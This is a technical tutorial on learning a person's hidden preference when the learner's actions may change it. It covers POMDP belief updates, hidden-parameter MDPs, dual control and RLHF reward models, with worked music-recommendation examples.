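# Learning a hidden preference when the learner's own actions can change it

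## Hidden parameters, beliefs and three ways an action can bear on a preference

Preference learning means working out what a person wants from what they say, click or choose. A music service does this while it is already playing songs, so it has to act on a guess and improve the guess as it goes. Most of the mathematics for this task assumes that the person's preference stays fixed while the learner is estimating it. That assumption is reasonable for a lifelong dislike of coriander, but less so for a taste in music, because people often come to like what they keep hearing, and the service picks what they hear.

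### Acting when the state is visible, and when it is hidden

The standard model of acting over time is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) uses the example of a robot finding its way around an office building. The *state* s is everything about the world at this moment that matters for what happens next, here the robot's position. An *action* a is a move the robot can make. A transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′, so the model can represent a robot that sometimes overshoots a turn. The *reward* R(s, a) is a number that scores taking action a in state s. A *policy* π is a rule that picks an action for each state, and the agent (the decision-maker, here the robot) looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward,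 usually giving later rewards less weight. An MDP assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and that the agent always knows which state it is in.

Real robots often fail the last condition, because one junction looks much like another. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, keeps everything else and gives the agent an *observation* o in place of a view of the state. The observation arrives with probability O(o | s′, a) after action a has led to state s′. The agent now has to carry a *belief* b, which is a probability distribution over the possible states. Its belief before any observation is the *prior*. The *likelihood* is the probability of the observation it actually made, worked out separately for each state it might be in. Bayes' rule turns the old belief into the new one:

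$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s', a)\,\sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{P(o \mid a, b)}$$

The sum updates the old belief to account for the action's effect. The likelihood then reweights the result by how probable the observation is in each state, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues work this through on a corridor of four squares with a goal on square 3. The robot is equally likely to start on square 1, 2 or 4. It can recognise the goal but cannot tell the other squares apart. It tries to move east, which succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west. If a wall blocks the move, it stays where it is. After the move, it does not see the goal. Its probability of being on square 1 drops from a third to 0.10, and the probabilities for squares 2 and 4 rise to 0.45 each. Both halves of the rule contributed to this change, since the move shifted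 probability eastwards and the absence of the goal ruled out square 3.

A properly computed belief contains all the useful information in the agent's history, so a policy for a POMDP can map beliefs to actions. A POMDP also does not distinguish between actions that gather information and actions that change the world. Kaelbling and colleagues consider this a strength because, in general, every action does both. For example, a robot that stops to ask the way is delayed, and a robot that drives into a wall learns about the dead end.

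A belief about a robot's position can leave out how the robot reached it, because nobody minds whether the robot became sure of being at the lift by reading a sign or by driving there. People do mind how a learner became sure of a preference. A music service that has found out that a listener loves jazz can end up with exactly the same belief about her as one that has made her love jazz, so the two can't be distinguished from the belief alone.

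### The preference parameter

The *preference parameter* θ is the hidden quantity that fixes how a person evaluates outcomes, and R_θ(s, a) is the reward that action a in state s has for a person whose preference is θ. The same song on the same evening can have a high reward under one θ and a low reward under another. The learner never observes θ, only *reports*, meaning whatever the person says, clicks or chooses. Each report is an observation in the POMDP sense, with a likelihood P(o | θ, a). If θ cannot change, the sum in Bayes' rule reduces to a single term, and the new belief is the old one times the likelihood, rescaled. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris (2013), in *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, make that assumption for hidden physical quantities such as the length of a bat, which stays the same for the whole swing.

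Papers differ on how much θ includes. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), θ covers everything that affects a person's evaluations, including beliefs and emotions. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) uses a separate variable for the person's beliefs about the world and keeps θ for what the person values. Suppose a listener skips a track because she thinks a machine composed it, then learns that her favourite pianist did, and plays it twice. Her θ has changed on the first, wider reading, but only her beliefs have changed on the second, narrower one. The narrower reading fits ordinary moral judgement better, since telling someone a fact and giving them a taste seem like different acts, but it leaves the learner with two hidden things to infer from one stream of clicks. The definitions below work on either reading,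 though the wider one counts more actions as changing θ, including almost any informative conversation.

### Where the action's arrow lands

Causal graphs help here. In such a graph an arrow from one thing to another means that changing the former would change the latter. With no interference, preference, report and belief form a chain:

θ → report → learner's belief

An action can affect this chain at any of its links, but people ordinarily speak of a system "affecting" someone's preferences without distinguishing these cases.

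An action can *reveal* θ. Asking "did you like that?" is the plain case. Think of the report as the answer the person would give if anyone asked. Asking leaves that answer as it was and decides only whether it reaches the learner:

θ → report → belief ← asking

How much the learner gains depends on the likelihood. If jazz lovers and jazz haters would answer a question the same way, the learner can't use the answer to tell them apart.

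An action can also *change the report* while leaving θ alone:

θ → report ← wording

People choose differently when they hear that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when they hear that it has a 10% mortality rate, even though the two phrases carry the same information. The patient's attitude to dying probably doesn't change with the phrasing. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies this old finding about phrasing to the ratings that AI companies collect to train language models.

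Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, came closer to isolating this link because they held θ fixed by design. They taught every subject the same scoring rule for a small driving game, then asked them to compare pairs of paths. One group was asked "Which path do you prefer?", another "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and another "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The question about immediate outcomes produced a small but statistically significant shift towards the path that collected more points on the way. The question about decision-making produced no significant shift. With only nine subjects per group, both results are weak evidence. In a follow-up with some randomness in the game and ten subjects per group, neither reworded question significantly shifted answers towards the criterion it was meant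 to favour.

A blunter intervention had a larger effect. When the same researchers showed participants each path's points total, or its shortfall from the best possible play, answers moved clearly towards whichever number was shown, in groups of about forty. So people's reports can change while the scoring rule behind them stays the same. But participants used that rule only for the experiment, and wording may affect a person's own tastes differently.

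Finally, an action can *change the preference*:

action → θ → report

A service that plays someone jazz every evening until she comes to like it has changed θ. Her reports also change as a result, and we would expect them to stay changed if the question were reworded or a different service asked it.

In the POMDP, an action's effect on θ belongs to the transition function T, while revealing θ and changing the report both belong to the observation function O. An action reveals θ to the extent that people with different θ tend to give different reports under that action. It changes the report to the extent that a person with the same θ would report differently under another action. Most real questions do some of each. A learner that knows how its wording affects the answers can correct for this by using the likelihood for that wording, but one that ignores the effect will attribute it to the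 person's preference.

### Telling the links apart in practice

Psychologists have had trouble with this for decades. In the "free-choice" experiment, a person rates some items, chooses between two they rated about equally, and then rates them all again. The chosen item's rating tends to go up and the rejected item's tends to go down, and for some fifty years researchers took this as evidence that choosing changes preferences. In *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, Izuma and Murayama (2013) warn that the design has a serious flaw, and that researchers kept publishing studies that used it even after Chen and Risen had pointed the flaw out.

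Such a design can mislead because ratings are noisy. Someone who rates two records equally and then picks one probably had a slight preference that the first rating missed, and the second rating will tend to agree with the choice even if θ never changed. A choice that reveals a preference then looks the same as one that changes it. Kanwal and Tran read the later literature as support for a real effect that occurs mostly where the initial preference is weak or uncertain. That is plausible, but weak preferences are also the ones that a single rating measures worst.

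Kanwal and Tran object to the whole scheme on more basic grounds. They hold that people often have no finished preference before they are asked. People construct one while answering, from the framing and whatever comparisons are at hand, so eliciting a preference also helps form it. If so, asking affects θ as well as the belief, and no question purely reveals a preference.

The graphs can represent much of this, since one action can have several arrows, but the practical question is how large each effect is. Ghafouri and colleagues list marks of a genuine preference that help to estimate these sizes: the answer stays the same over time and across equivalent wordings, predicts what the person chooses, and fits with related attitudes. A changed answer probably reflects a change in the report if it reverts as soon as the old wording returns, and more likely reflects a change in θ if it persists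 for weeks and under several wordings. The test is fallible because people remember what they said last time and may stick to it.

It also presupposes that θ exists, and sometimes it seems not to. Ghafouri and colleagues cite Converse's survey work from 1964, in which people who were asked the same political question months apart gave answers so weakly related that many of them seemed to have no opinion. For such answers, there is no arrow from θ to the report, and a learner that updates on them is fitting noise. They distinguish this from the case of someone who picks one option over another in 75% of contexts. That person may well have a weak preference, which a likelihood with probabilities below 1 describes well.

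### Exogenous and influenceable preferences

The next definition depends only on the arrow into θ. A preference is *exogenous* if its value, whether fixed or changing over time, does not depend on the learner's actions, and *influenceable* if its later value does. In the graph, a preference is exogenous when no path of arrows leads from the learner's actions to any later θ.

To say that a particular policy has influenced someone, one needs something to compare it with. Carroll and colleagues use an *inaction policy*, written π_noop, under which the system does nothing at every step, and they say that a policy influences the preference if it changes the probabilities of the possible courses of θ relative to inaction. An exogenous preference is then one that no available policy influences:

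$$P(\theta_0, \theta_1, \dots, \theta_H \mid \pi) = P(\theta_0, \theta_1, \dots, \theta_H \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi$$

where H is the last step. It may be unclear what doing nothing amounts to for a service whose whole business is recommending things. The definition of exogenous survives that difficulty, because it can equally say that the probabilities are the same under every policy.

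An exogenous preference can change over time. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that adolescents care more about novelty and the approval of their peers, and that older people put more weight on close relationships. A learner that serves someone for thirty years has to keep up with such changes, even if its actions did not cause them.

An action can also change a preference indirectly, by changing the person's surroundings. If a music service never plays jazz but keeps sending a listener to a bar where a jazz band happens to play, the visits may change her taste. A check for direct arrows alone would misclassify that preference as exogenous. In the dynamic-reward model of Carroll and colleagues, a single transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) updates the state and the preference together, which allows for both direct and indirect effects.

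Whether a preference is influenceable depends on the person and the available actions, not on which policy the learner follows. A preference can therefore be influenceable even if the learner's current policy does not influence it.

### A person who prefers A or B

A small invented example will carry the calculations. Each day a service plays one of two kinds of music, A or B, and the person reports liking it or not. The person is either an A-lover (θ = θ_A) or a B-lover (θ = θ_B), and the learner's prior is 1/2 for each. The probability that the person likes the day's music depends on θ and on what the service played:

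| | Service plays A | Service plays B |
|---|---|---|
| A-lover | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| B-lover | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The person reports honestly, and the service asks the same question in the same words every day, so only θ and the music affect the report. Given θ and the day's music, one day's report does not depend on earlier ones. A play gives a reward of 1 if the person likes it and 0 otherwise, so each entry in the table is both the likelihood of a "liked" report and the expected reward R_θ(a). There is no other state to track, so s drops out. The numbers are deliberately asymmetric, with an A-lover more likely to like A than a B-lover is to like B.

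In the fixed version θ never changes. In the influenceable version, each play of A turns a B-lover into an A-lover with probability 0.1:

$$P(\theta_{t+1} = \theta_A \mid \theta_t = \theta_B,\ \text{play A}) = 0.1$$

An A-lover never becomes a B-lover, and playing B doesn't change anyone's preference. The change comes after that day's report, so a B-lover who converts on Tuesday still answers as a B-lover that day and first answers as an A-lover on Wednesday. In the POMDP above, the observation came after the change of state. Kaelbling and colleagues note that a model can tie the observation to the earlier state instead without gaining or losing expressive power. The order does affect the calculation, because the learner here has to update on the day's report first and then allow for a possible conversion.

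## Hidden-parameter decision models: inferring the parameter apart from learning the policy

With θ fixed, the music service meets a series of listeners, each with a taste that it must discover and cannot change. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris designed the hidden-parameter Markov decision process, or HiP-MDP, for problems like this, though their examples are physical. An agent that has driven several cars should only have to find out how the next one handles, rather than learn to drive from scratch.

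### A family of tasks

A HiP-MDP has seven components:

$$\{S, A, \Theta, T, R, \gamma, P_\Theta\}$$

S, A and R are the states, actions and reward of an ordinary MDP, and γ, a number below 1, is the discount on later rewards. Θ is the set of values that the hidden parameter can take. P_Θ is a prior over that set that describes how common each value is among the tasks the agent may meet. The transition function T(s′ | s, a, θ) depends on θ as well as on the state and action. Each value of θ gives one ordinary MDP, so the seven components together describe a family of MDPs.

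The model assumes that a small number of hidden parameters would fully specify the dynamics if the agent knew them. It also assumes that each task's θ is drawn from P_Θ when the task begins and stays fixed until it ends, and that the agent knows when one task ends and another begins.

A music service satisfies the last assumption if every listener has her own account. It violates the assumption if a family shares one, because nobody tells the service when a teenager takes over from her father. The service would then average their two tastes into one belief that fits neither of them.

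A HiP-MDP is a simpler kind of POMDP in which the only hidden state is θ. Because θ has no dynamics, it is considerably easier to infer, as Doshi-Velez and Konidaris point out.

### Learning the family, then placing a new task in it

The agent begins with a large batch of recorded data from several tasks in the family, and uses it to learn what the tasks have in common. In the original method, the change in coordinate d of the state after action a is a weighted sum:

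$$\Delta_d = \sum_k z_{kad}\, w_k\, f_{kad}(s) + \text{noise}$$

All tasks in the family share the functions f, but the weights w differ from task to task. Each z is 0 or 1 and determines whether factor k matters for that coordinate under that action. The weights are the learner's own description of the task and need not match physical quantities such as mass or length. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris fitted the functions with Gaussian processes, a method for estimating smooth unknown functions, and used a prior that allowed them to infer the number of factors from the data.

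When a new task arrives, the agent keeps f and z as they are and has only w to learn. Its belief about w is Gaussian, so a mean μ and a precision Λ describe it completely. (Precision is the inverse of the covariance, so high precision means little uncertainty.) The arithmetic is simplest if the agent stores h = Λμ in place of the mean. Let F be the matrix of values that the functions take at the present state under the chosen action, Σ the covariance of the noise, and Δ the change in state that the agent observed. The two updates are:

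$$h_{t+1} = h_t + F^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\Delta$$

$$\Lambda_{t+1} = \Lambda_t + F^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}F$$

Suppose there is one weight, with prior mean 0 and precision 1, and the noise has variance 1. The agent takes an action for which F = 2 and observes a change of 4. Then h goes from 0 to 8 and Λ goes from 1 to 5, so the new mean is 8/5 = 1.6. The observation alone would give an estimate of 4/2 = 2, which the prior pulls towards 0.

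The second update never subtracts anything, so the agent can only become more certain of w as time passes. That is correct for the length of a bat and wrong for anything that drifts. Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, write the assumption out as a transition for θ:

$$p(\theta_{k+1} \mid \theta_k) = \delta(\theta_{k+1} - \theta_k)$$

The δ puts all the probability on the old value. The paper mentions that this could be relaxed to a random drift, which would add some terms. But the drift still wouldn't depend on the agent's actions, so it would cover an exogenous preference that changes over time but not one the agent can influence.

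The action affects the updates only through F. An action with F = 0 leaves the belief unchanged, and one with a large F sharpens it a lot.

Once the agent has a belief about w, it needs a policy. It can plan in the fitted model as if the mean of the belief were the true value of w, or it can plan with the whole belief. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris used the mean because exact planning with the whole belief is PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows an efficient general algorithm for such problems.

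They tested the method on two standard problems. In cartpole, a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright, and they varied the pole's mass and length. After learning the family of tasks from seven settings, the agent got 50 observations from a new task and predicted what would happen next. Its mean squared error for changes in the pole's angular velocity was 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ for a single model fit to all the past data with no distinction between tasks, and 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ for a model fit only to the 50 new observations. Averaged over all four coordinates, its error was only slightly lower than the single model's (2.6 against 2.7 × 10⁻⁴), because nearly all of the error came from the pole's angle, whose change at each step does not depend directly on the pole's mass or length. Cartpole could test only prediction, because the same policy balances every pole.

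Acrobot, a two-link pendulum that the agent swings up by applying torque at the joint, also tests control. A policy that works for one pair of link masses generally works badly for another. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris learned the task family from eight pairs of masses, then ran 30 trials on each of sixteen pairs. The agent updated its belief during each episode and its policy at the end. It came close to the best achievable performance by the fifth episode, while an agent that started from one averaged model needed fifteen. Half of the sixteen test pairs were also in the training batch, so the result is better evidence of fast task identification than of generalisation to new tasks.

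### Alternating between the embedding, the network and the policy

The weighted sum is limited because its functions take only the state as input, so the hidden parameter can rescale their effects but cannot interact with the state in a more complicated way. The original method also required every training task to pass through the same combinations of state and action, which an engineer can arrange for a robot but nobody can arrange for patients.

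*Robust and Efficient Transfer Learning with Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Killian, Konidaris and colleagues, 2017) replaced the sum with one neural network that takes the state, the action and w and predicts the next state. The paper calls w an *embedding*, a short list of numbers (five in the experiments) that locates the task within the family. The network is Bayesian, meaning it keeps a distribution over its own parameters, so its predictions come with a measure of uncertainty.

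1. Draw a starting embedding w from the prior and initialise a policy at random.
2. Run one exploratory episode in the real task and store every transition.
3. Hold the network fixed and adjust w so that the network's predictions fit those transitions better.
4. Adjust the network's parameters on the same data, and keep alternating with step 3 in small moves.
5. Simulate 500 episodes inside the fitted model and train the policy on them.
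6. Go back to the real task with the new policy. If the model's predictions turn out to be inaccurate, repeat steps 3 to 5.

The updates need to be small. When Killian and colleagues updated the network too aggressively, its output stopped depending on the embedding, and when they updated the embedding too aggressively, its output stopped depending on the state. Data from one task therefore revise both the model of the whole task family and the estimate of where this task lies in it, and the two revisions are alternative ways to fit the same observations. The policy is more separate, since it learns only from simulated transitions after the fitting is over.

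Killian and colleagues ran their most ambitious test on a simulator of HIV infection. Six blood markers describe a patient's state, and 22 hidden parameters govern how the virus and the patient's cells behave. Every five days the agent prescribes drugs from one of two classes, both, or neither. They trained the network on 500 episodes from each of five simulated patients, then gave the agent a new patient. After one episode, it had a better policy than four alternatives: a version with the old weighted sum, a single model averaged over all patients, a model trained from scratch, and an agent that learned a policy directly from experience, without a model. On acrobot, it also needed one episode, while the other model-based methods needed two.

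One episode here is 200 steps of five days each, or 1,000 days of treatment under a policy that had not yet learned anything about the patient. Killian and colleagues also discarded simulated patients whose parameters made the equations unstable. The experiment therefore supports the claim that an embedding captures differences between patients efficiently, but it is much weaker evidence that the first episode could be collected in practice. Preference learners face a milder version of this problem, because people stop using a service that misjudges what they want for long enough.

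### Moving the hidden parameter into the reward

In all these experiments, the agent knew the reward function, which was the same for every task. The simulated patients responded differently to drugs, but the definition of a healthy patient stayed constant. When the hidden parameter is a preference, the reward function is the unknown part. The music service can predict what happens when it plays a song, but it has to learn how much the listener values the song.

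In *Generalized Hidden Parameter MDPs*, Perez, Such and Karaletsos (2020) let the hidden parameters affect both a task's dynamics, T_θ, and its reward, R_θ. One of their examples is a robot arm that must deliver a load of unknown weight to an unknown destination. The weight affects what the arm's movements do, and the destination affects which movements are worth making.

The model has two versions. One represents everything hidden with a single embedding, and the other uses separate embeddings for the dynamics and the reward. Separate embeddings should need less data. For example, three independent factors with ten possible values each have 1,000 combinations, but only 30 individual values to learn about. In both versions, when the agent meets a new task, it freezes its networks, resets its belief about the embedding to the prior, and updates only that belief. This separates inferring the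 parameter from learning the policy more cleanly than Killian and colleagues' algorithm does.

In the main test, a simulated four-legged robot had to discover which of its legs was unresponsive (dynamics) and which direction of running earned reward (reward). Perez and colleagues trained on 12 of 28 combinations. On five combinations absent from training, both versions did equally well and beat PEARL, a method that learns a policy directly, even though PEARL had up to about fifteen times as much data. The version with separate embeddings did better than the other only when the robot had to run in a direction it had never encountered in training.

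In a smaller test with a pole on a cart, the experimenters moved the goal without warning in the fourth episode. As the agent kept updating, its estimate of the goal changed but its estimates of the physical parameters did not. A learner of this kind can therefore notice that the reward has changed without mistaking it for a change in the world. However, the agent's own actions could not move the goal in this test.

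The robot received a numerical reward after every step and fitted R_θ to those numbers, whereas a preference learner has only reports. The usual substitute for the numerical reward is a reward model of the kind that companies fit to human judgements.

### What separation means

Suppose that the learner has a model of the family, and write o_k for everything it observes after action a_k in state s_k, including the next state. The probability of a whole history under a given θ is a product with two kinds of factor. Some are probabilities of observations, and these depend on θ. The others are the probabilities with which the learner's own policy chose each action, and these do not, because the learner cannot see θ and has to choose on the basis of the history alone. In Bayes' rule the policy's factors are the same for every θ and cancel:

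$$b_t(\theta) \propto P_\Theta(\theta) \prod_{k=1}^{t} P(o_k \mid \theta, s_k, a_k)$$

So inferring the parameter requires knowing which actions the learner took, but not why it took them. A second computer could compute the same belief from the log without access to the policy.

On the other side, the policy does not need the log, because the physical state and the belief together hold everything useful in it. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the name *hyperstate* for this pair and notes that the usual equations for MDPs still apply to it. If V(s, b) is the highest expected total reward from state s with belief b, then

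$$V(s, b) = \max_a \Big[ \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, R_\theta(s, a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\, V(s', b') \Big]$$

where b′ is the belief after the next observation. Researchers call planning with this equation *Bayes-adaptive planning*. A designer can therefore build one component that turns the history into a belief and another that turns the state and belief into an action.

Both of these facts hold for POMDPs in general, provided the learner knows the right model. When θ is fixed, actions appear in the formula for the belief only as conditions on the evidence, so the learner doesn't need to model what its actions do to θ. The product is also the same in any order, so a report from last month counts as much as one from today. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey of agents that learn how to learn new tasks, describes how PEARL builds in this order-independence by giving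 each transition its own factor in the belief. Since every value of θ defines an ordinary MDP, an engineer can solve for a good policy for each value in advance and look up the right one later.

Inferring the parameter can be separated from learning the policy, but the two are not independent. The belief b′ in the equation depends on the action a, because some actions produce more informative evidence than others. The policy therefore strongly affects how soon the learner identifies the person's hidden parameter, although it doesn't change the parameter itself.

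### The music service with a fixed listener

The music example shows both halves at work. An A-lover likes a play of A with probability 0.9 and a B-lover with probability 0.3, so each "liked" report after a play of A multiplies the odds in favour of A-lover by 0.9/0.3 = 3. The odds begin at 1 to 1. After three plays of A, each liked, they have gone to 3, then 9, then 27 to 1:

$$P(\theta_A) = \frac{3}{4} = 0.75, \qquad \frac{9}{10} = 0.90, \qquad \frac{27}{28} \approx 0.964$$

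If she had disliked one of the three, the factor for that day would have been 0.1/0.7 = 1/7. The final odds would then be 9 to 7, a probability of about 0.56, whichever day it was. One dislike nearly cancels two likes because A-lovers rarely dislike A.

Let p be the probability that the listener is an A-lover. The expected reward is 0.3 + 0.6p for playing A and 0.6 − 0.3p for playing B, so A is the better choice for today whenever p is above 1/3. Starting from p = 0.5, the service plays A and keeps playing it as the likes come in. Playing A is also more informative, so in this case the service doesn't have to choose between immediate reward and information.

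### Acting on a best guess, and acting to learn

A conflict appears if A-lovers are less common. Suppose p starts at 0.3 and the service has two days with the listener. The service could treat her as the more probable type, use the full belief but consider only the current day's reward, or plan both days together, taking into account what it will learn on the first day.

| How the service plans | First day | Second day | Expected likes over two days |
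|---|---|---|---|
| On its best guess | B | B | 1.020 |
| With the belief, one day at a time | B | B if she liked it, otherwise A | 1.062 |
| With the belief, both days together | A | A if she liked it, otherwise B | 1.089 |

On the first day, A has an expected reward of 0.48 and B has 0.51. A service that plans both days together chooses A, giving up 0.03 on the first day to raise the expected reward on the second from 0.552 to 0.609. The second-day reward is higher because a reaction to A distinguishes the two types better than a reaction to B does.

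The best-guess service also loses in another way. If the listener dislikes B on the first day, p rises to 0.43, which is above the threshold of 1/3. But "B-lover" is still the more probable type, so the service plays B again. It would switch only after two dislikes in a row. The service does learn, but only from the listener's reactions to what its current guess leads it to play.

Control engineers have studied this trade-off since about 1960, when Feldbaum gave the name *dual control* to choosing actions both for their immediate effect and for what they will reveal. Acting on the point estimate is what they call *certainty equivalence*. Klenske and Hennig compare the options on a system with a single number x that the controller has to bring to zero:

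$$x_{k+1} = a x_k + g u_k + \text{noise}$$

Here u is the control, and the controller knows a but is unsure of the gain g, about which its belief has mean μ and variance σ². Each unit of u² costs U. The certainty-equivalent control and the "cautious" control, which minimises the expected cost of one step under the full belief, are:

$$u_{\text{CE}} = -\frac{a\mu x}{U + \mu^2}, \qquad u_{\text{cautious}} = -\frac{a\mu x}{U + \sigma^2 + \mu^2}$$

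The two controllers differ only in the σ² in the denominator. The certainty-equivalent controller acts just as forcefully when g is almost unknown, and often overshoots. The cautious controller acts more gently the more uncertain g is. When σ² is very large, it hardly acts at all, and since a tiny u reveals almost nothing about g, σ² stays large. Engineers call this the "turn-off phenomenon". Similarly, an assistant that is too unsure of someone's taste to recommend anything learns little about that taste and stays unsure.

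The cautious rule is exactly optimal when one step remains. With two steps to go, Klenske and Hennig found by simulation that the average cost was lowest at two values of u, one on either side of zero, so the best controller pushes the system to see how it responds. To explore, the controller therefore had to plan for the belief it would have later, as well as keep a full belief. Perez and colleagues' robot does not plan this way. It scores each sequence of actions by its average reward over samples from the belief, without allowing for later actions in the sequence to depend on earlier results. It replans at every step using what it has observed, but it never chooses an action for the information it would provide.

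When is the best guess good enough? Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, examine this in about the smallest setting that still contains the problem. The learner chooses an input u and observes y = θu + e, where e is noise with variance 1. If its belief about the fixed θ has variance v, then afterwards

$$v' = \frac{v}{1 + v u^2}$$

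If v starts at 1, the learner learns nothing from an input of 0, while an input of 1 halves the variance and an input of 3 cuts it to a tenth.

According to *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026), Bar-Shalom and Tse's classic theorem is that certainty equivalence, or acting as if the best guess were correct, is optimal for linear systems with quadratic costs if and only if the control cannot affect how uncertain the learner will be. Derpich and Yüksel later found a flaw in the proof of the "only if" half and gave a counterexample. Wang and colleagues consider the cost instead of the uncertainty. They show that if acting on the best guess already minimises the immediate cost, it remains optimal for a single planning step whenever the expected later cost does not depend on the present input. This condition can hold even when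 the input changes the variance, but they leave open when it holds at every step of a longer plan.

The same idea applies to preferences. Information about θ is worth giving up reward for only if it would lead the learner to act differently and better. If A-lovers and B-lovers both liked A best, the service could always play A and lose nothing by not knowing which kind of listener it had.

Exact planning over beliefs is infeasible for most problems of realistic size, so practical methods approximate it. One popular method, *posterior sampling*, draws a single θ from the belief, acts for an episode as if that θ were true, updates the belief, and draws again. This explores, but sometimes inefficiently. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a robot chef looking for a stove somewhere along a curved counter. The best search is to walk along the counter until it finds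 the stove. A chef that uses posterior sampling instead picks one spot, walks straight to it, and tries another spot in the next episode.

*VariBAD* (2019) instead trains a network to map its own learned belief directly to actions. On a small grid with a hidden goal, it came close to the Bayes-optimal strategy, and from the third attempt it matched an agent that knew where the goal was. However, it must be trained on a wide range of tasks from the same family, which a service with a new kind of customer may not have.

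### Where the method stands

Recent papers mostly use the HiP-MDP to state a problem, then solve it with newer networks. *Performance Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Sequential Experimental Design* (2025) uses it to plan a series of experiments. As in 2013, training draws a parameter θ from the prior at the start of each episode and keeps it fixed until the last experiment. The sole aim here is to gain information about θ, whereas Doshi-Velez and Konidaris used that information only to do the task well.

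*PrivilegedDreamer* (2025) is closer to the original purpose. Its agent explicitly estimates the hidden parameters and feeds the estimates into its world model and policy. On five HiP-MDP tasks, it earned 41% more reward on average than competing methods, with an especially large lead on the two tasks that had hidden parameters in the reward. That is encouraging for preference learning, but "privileged" information in this field means information that a simulator can supply during training, such as an object's true mass. No simulator can supply a real person's true θ, so a preference learner would have to train its estimator on reports or on simulated people with made-up preferences.

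People appear in these models mainly as partners. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) defines a two-player HiP-MDP in which the hidden parameter represents the partner's strategy and affects both the transitions and the rewards. When the parameter is fixed, the problem reduces to a standard MDP. Treating the parameter as fixed is harder to justify here than it was for cars and pendulums, because a human partner usually adapts to whoever they are working with.

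Other work drops the assumption. *Situationally-Aware Dynamics Learning* (2025) applies the generalised model, with a belief over the hidden parameters, to environments whose unobservable conditions change. *Ada-Diffuser* (2026) describes the HiP-MDP as a special case of the *contextual MDP*, a model in which a background context determines the dynamics and rewards. In the HiP-MDP, this context is hidden and stays fixed for an episode. The paper also points to extensions in which the context evolves from one episode to the next.

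*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) goes further on the reward side by modeling an expert who may pursue a different hidden intention at each time step, each with its own reward function. It learns from data how the expert's observations affect which intention is active. This is much closer to how people behave, since someone who is hungry, eats and then wants to sleep changes reward functions along the way. However, the learner works from recorded demonstrations, so its actions can't affect which intention the expert has next.

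## Preference learning from human feedback, compared with hidden-parameter models

The agents in hidden-parameter models could measure changes in the state and, where the reward was unknown, the reward itself. A company that trains a chatbot cannot directly measure how much people value an answer, so it asks them. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes traditional RLHF as learning a reward function from people's preferences, then using reinforcement learning to train a policy that scores well on it.

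### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

Raters usually compare two outputs, x and y, and pick the better one. The *reward model* r gives each output a number, and the Bradley–Terry model turns the two numbers into the probability of each choice:

$$P(x \text{ preferred to } y) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-(r(x) - r(y))\big)}$$

If r(x) = 2 and r(y) = 1, the probability that a rater picks x is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. The learner fits r by minimizing the total loss over all comparisons. The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability of the rater's choice under r. Here it is 0.31 if she picked x and 1.31 if she picked y. If 73 of every 100 raters pick x, the total loss is lowest when r(x) − r(y) is about 1.

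When the outputs are paths through a game, r(x) is normally the sum of the rewards along the path, and only the difference between the two paths' sums affects the predicted choice. In the driving game that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used, a move on plain road loses 1 point and reaching the destination gains 50. Suppose a learner adds 2 points to every move. All three-move paths gain 6 points, so the model predicts the same choices between them. But the car now gains a point per move, and its best policy is to drive around forever. Comparisons between paths of equal length cannot rule out this reward function. For this reason, in 72 of the 500 pairs in the researchers' later experiments, one path reached an end state early.

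### Training the policy, then asking again

In the second stage, the policy produces outputs, the reward model scores them without any need for raters, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. For a chatbot, the state is the conversation so far and the action is the next reply. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, because the reward model is less reliable on outputs unlike those the raters compared.

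Inference and policy learning are thus separate here too. The probability of the raters' choices depends on r and the pairs they saw, but not on why they saw those pairs, just as the belief in a HiP-MDP depended on the agent's actions but not its reasons for them. One team could fit the reward model to a file of comparisons, and another could train the policy later. Newer direct methods skip the reward model and fit the policy to the comparisons, but Dandekar and colleagues point out that these methods make the same assumptions about how raters choose.

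The policy normally trains against a single fitted r, whereas a Bayes-adaptive planner maintains a belief over the alternatives. This is certainty equivalence again, and it has similar drawbacks. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, argue that RLHF does not encourage a model to stay uncertain about what its user wants. Training a model to produce single replies that are rated highly also discourages clarifying questions, because their benefit comes a turn later.

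Developers can repeat the two stages, showing raters the current policy's outputs, refitting the reward model to their choices and training the policy again. The policy then affects its own evidence, at least by determining which outputs the raters compare. This choice of outputs does no harm if each answer depends only on the pair shown, and it usually helps, because raters can correct whatever the policy has started to overdo. But someone who has read a thousand of a chatbot's replies may judge the next one by a different standard, or may have come to like its style. In either case, the reward model will be wrong if it is fitted as though the answers from every round were evidence about the same r.

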